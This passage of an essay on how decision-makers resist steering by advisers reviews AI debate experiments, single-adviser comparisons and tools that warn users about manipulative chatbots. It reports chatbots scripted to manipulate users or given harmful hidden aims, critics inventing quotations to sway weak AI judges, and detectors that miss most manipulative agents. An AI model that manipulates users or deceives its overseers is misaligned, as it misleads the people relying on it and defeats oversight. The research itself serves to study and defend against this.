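George also wanted a custodian who would strengthen the weaker side and find someone to argue for an option nobody was defending. He warned that the custodian shouldn't also be an advocate.

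Morton Halperin, who helped design the Nixon White House's national security system in 1968, wanted it to give the president real options. *The Nixon Administration National Security Council* (1999), the National Security Council Project's transcript of a discussion among former officials, describes the dispute that followed. Under the plan, State Department officials would run the studies, but the results would go to a review group under Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser. The department objected to losing control of the agenda, and Nixon overruled it.

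A safeguard that puts one official in charge of the list of options can make that official a new agenda setter. Halperin says the system worked for nine to twelve months and then broke down. He left at about the time he thought it began to fail, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Kissinger both ran the process and advised the president on what to do, and the National Security Council Project credits him with more operational control of policy than anyone else who had held the post.

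### Paying someone to object

A devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured plan, takes less work than assigning a full team to each option. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the experiments on this method and found that people decided better after hearing an expert's plan and a devil's advocate's critique of it than after hearing the plan alone. But groups may dislike the method. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups of business students made better recommendations with a devil's advocate than when they sought consensus, but they were less satisfied and less keen to work together again.

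A devil's advocate who is playing a part may also be less effective than someone who sincerely disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that sincere dissent led people to more original thoughts than role-played dissent did. George Ball was a sincere dissenter on Vietnam in the Johnson administration. James Thomson, a former official, wrote in 1968 that Ball's colleagues had turned him into a kind of official devil's advocate. They could listen to him, feel that they had heard the other side, and carry on.

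A devil's advocate also solves only part of the problem. He can show the director that the booking system is a poor buy, but his criticism doesn't improve a weak staffing plan.

### Rival advisers with the same interest

Competition between advisers works when at least one of them gains by telling the principal what the others have hidden. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that even a naive decision-maker can become well informed if the advisers can prove what they know and their interests are sufficiently opposed. If the director's adviser leaves out the staffing plan, the nurses' union has a strong reason to show it to her.

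A second software consultant may recommend a different booking system and argue fiercely with the first over which is better, but neither gains by telling their client that staff would serve her best. In another paper from 2001, Krishna and Morgan studied a principal who consults two fully informed experts in turn, neither of whom can prove what they say. The principal always gains by consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

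The person who decides has to choose advisers by what they stand to gain, which isn't always easy to see. The officials who prepared President Johnson's options in 1964 disagreed about a great deal, but each faction had its own reason to want pressure on North Vietnam.

### One AI adviser or two

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have since compared debate with a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

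In early experiments, the advisers had read a story that the judge could see only in short quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human advisers, mostly from a university debating team, while *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI systems. Later experiments were about facts about the world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology. The table shows how often human judges picked the right answer.

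| Experiment | Without advice | After one adviser | After two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

Where the first column has two figures, they are the starting scores of the group that later heard one adviser and the group that later heard two. Judges did 9 or 10 points better with two advisers than with one in every experiment. The gap in the last row is harder to interpret because the groups started 10 points apart. In that experiment, people who heard a debate improved reliably on their own first answers but finished only 8 points above a coin toss.

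In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 per cent of the time after hearing a single adviser argue against it. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was clearest among people who accepted mainstream science. Among sceptics, the advantage was about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, using an AI system as the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made it less accurate. If that holds generally, a principal who relies on one AI adviser becomes more likely to decide wrongly as the adviser improves. But Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and a single adviser when GPT-4, a 2023 model, made the arguments.

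Replacing the human judge with an AI system gives mixed results. On tasks with no text hidden from the judge, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found little or no advantage for debate over a judge that answered alone. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent, while the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

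Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One system, the adviser, solved a programming or logic problem, and another, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. Neither had to defend an answer it considered wrong, which makes the comparison with a single adviser fairer. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of adviser and judge, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them.

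Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A principal could therefore get most of the benefit from one independent critique, which takes much less work than a full debate. But the tasks, unlike a hospital's plans, had answers that a computer could verify.

Critics can also mislead. One test in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a deliberately weakened AI judge, and the critic routinely invented quotations and easily swayed the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the wider risk that debaters learn to persuade at the expense of truth. The early experiments protected judges by marking which quotations came from the story.

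*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) extends that idea to a user with a single adviser. The user would accept a claim only if it passed a series of checks. If each check independently let a false claim through 30 per cent of the time, the claim would pass three checks less than 3 per cent of the time. The user needs to know how often the checks fail and how often she carries them out wrongly.

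Debate also takes people's time. Each COVID-19 claim took about 11 minutes, even though the question was only whether it was true or false. Using several judges can raise accuracy further. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into a vote weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

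For a principal worried about steering, the main limitation of these experiments is that nearly all the judges were assessing answers that someone else had given them. The experiments show that an opponent helps people judge the options they are given, which is relevant when an agent weakens the rival options or slants its descriptions. They don't show that an opponent helps when the agent leaves an option out. Two AI systems arguing over longer opening hours and a booking system might never mention staff. The second system would have to be free to propose its own plans to cover that case, as in Drexler's open agency model.

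### Striking out the shared item

If the director asks what the options have in common, as Obama did, and finds that they all include the booking system, she should then ask for the best plan without it. It is safer to have the adviser remove the booking system from his existing staffing plan than to have him write a new plan, because he had reason to make the existing one as good as possible and could write the new one badly.

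Striking part of a proposal works best if the adviser doesn't expect it. If he knows the decision-maker will strike the booking software, he gains nothing by offering the staffing plan and may leave it out, just as he would if she set too high a standard for approval. He could also tie the two together, for instance by proposing staff rotas that only the booking software can produce. She would then need an expert to tell her whether the connection was necessary. No published experiment appears to have tested this safeguard.

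### Taking control of the presentation

If the director's secretary shuffles the plans, the plan listed first may still have an advantage, but the adviser no longer decides which plan that is. If an AI system makes the choice, it can go through the options twice, in opposite orders, as Khan and colleagues had their AI judges do. If the two answers differ, the principal knows that the order decided the result. This check doubles the computation.

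Comparing plans in pairs weakens decoys. When the director compares hiring staff with the better booking system, she doesn't see the inferior one that would make it look good, though she may remember it. But three plans need 3 comparisons and ten need 45. Her answers may also form a cycle, as a group's votes can, where she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Presenting every option in the same format lets people compare facts that mean little alone. In 1996 Christopher Hsee asked people to price two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in like-new condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People shown only the smaller dictionary offered more than people shown only the larger one, but people shown both offered more for the larger. An adviser can exploit this by giving the staffing plan's cost but not its effect on waiting times. A form with the same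 headings for every plan would prevent that. It should include both the number of patients a plan would help and the number it would leave waiting, so that the adviser can't choose the more flattering figure. Scores out of ten are riskier because they may make decoys more effective.

### Do warnings change what people choose?

Several research groups have built tools that monitor a conversation with an AI system and warn the user about manipulation. These tools examine what the system writes, so they can't detect a plan the system left out.

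In *AI Watchdog* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. They scripted ten attempts at manipulation into the two conversations. In one attempt, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Some participants saw a cartoon dog that barked when a second AI system detected manipulation. Others got only a briefing beforehand, and others got no help.

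| Help | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss had a statistically reliable effect on their choices. With it, 13 per cent chose the worse hotel, against 50 per cent of those without help. But people who got this warning flagged hardly any more messages than those without help, and reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Requiring a reply had no clear benefit, though with 30 people in each group the study could have missed a modest one.

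The dog also barked about four times, on average, during the 18 messages that weren't scripted to manipulate. Human reviewers found manipulation in only about 2 per cent of a sample of such messages, so most of these barks were false alarms. False alarms may lead people to reject good suggestions, and the figures above don't include this effect.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply, followed by labels that named the tactics in each message and the aim they might serve. On a 100-point scale, people without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with the labels.

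In Smith and colleagues' study, the labels did change awareness. People who saw them rated the advice as more biased and the chatbot as less ethical. They were also less inclined to act on the advice, though this effect was smaller. The study measured beliefs and intentions, not real choices. One drawback was that people who saw the labels lost more of their belief that AI assistants in general act in users' interests.

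The labels in that test were also unusually good, because they came from the chatbot's own plan for each message. A real tool would have to work from the text alone. When two of the researchers tried this, they agreed only moderately about which tactics the messages contained, and an AI classifier's labels hardly matched either person's. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025), in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, also found manipulation hard to detect in a small study with simulated users. Their detector flagged almost no honest assistants but missed 73 per cent of the manipulative ones. The miss rate fell to 20 per cent when the detector scored each conversation from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no.
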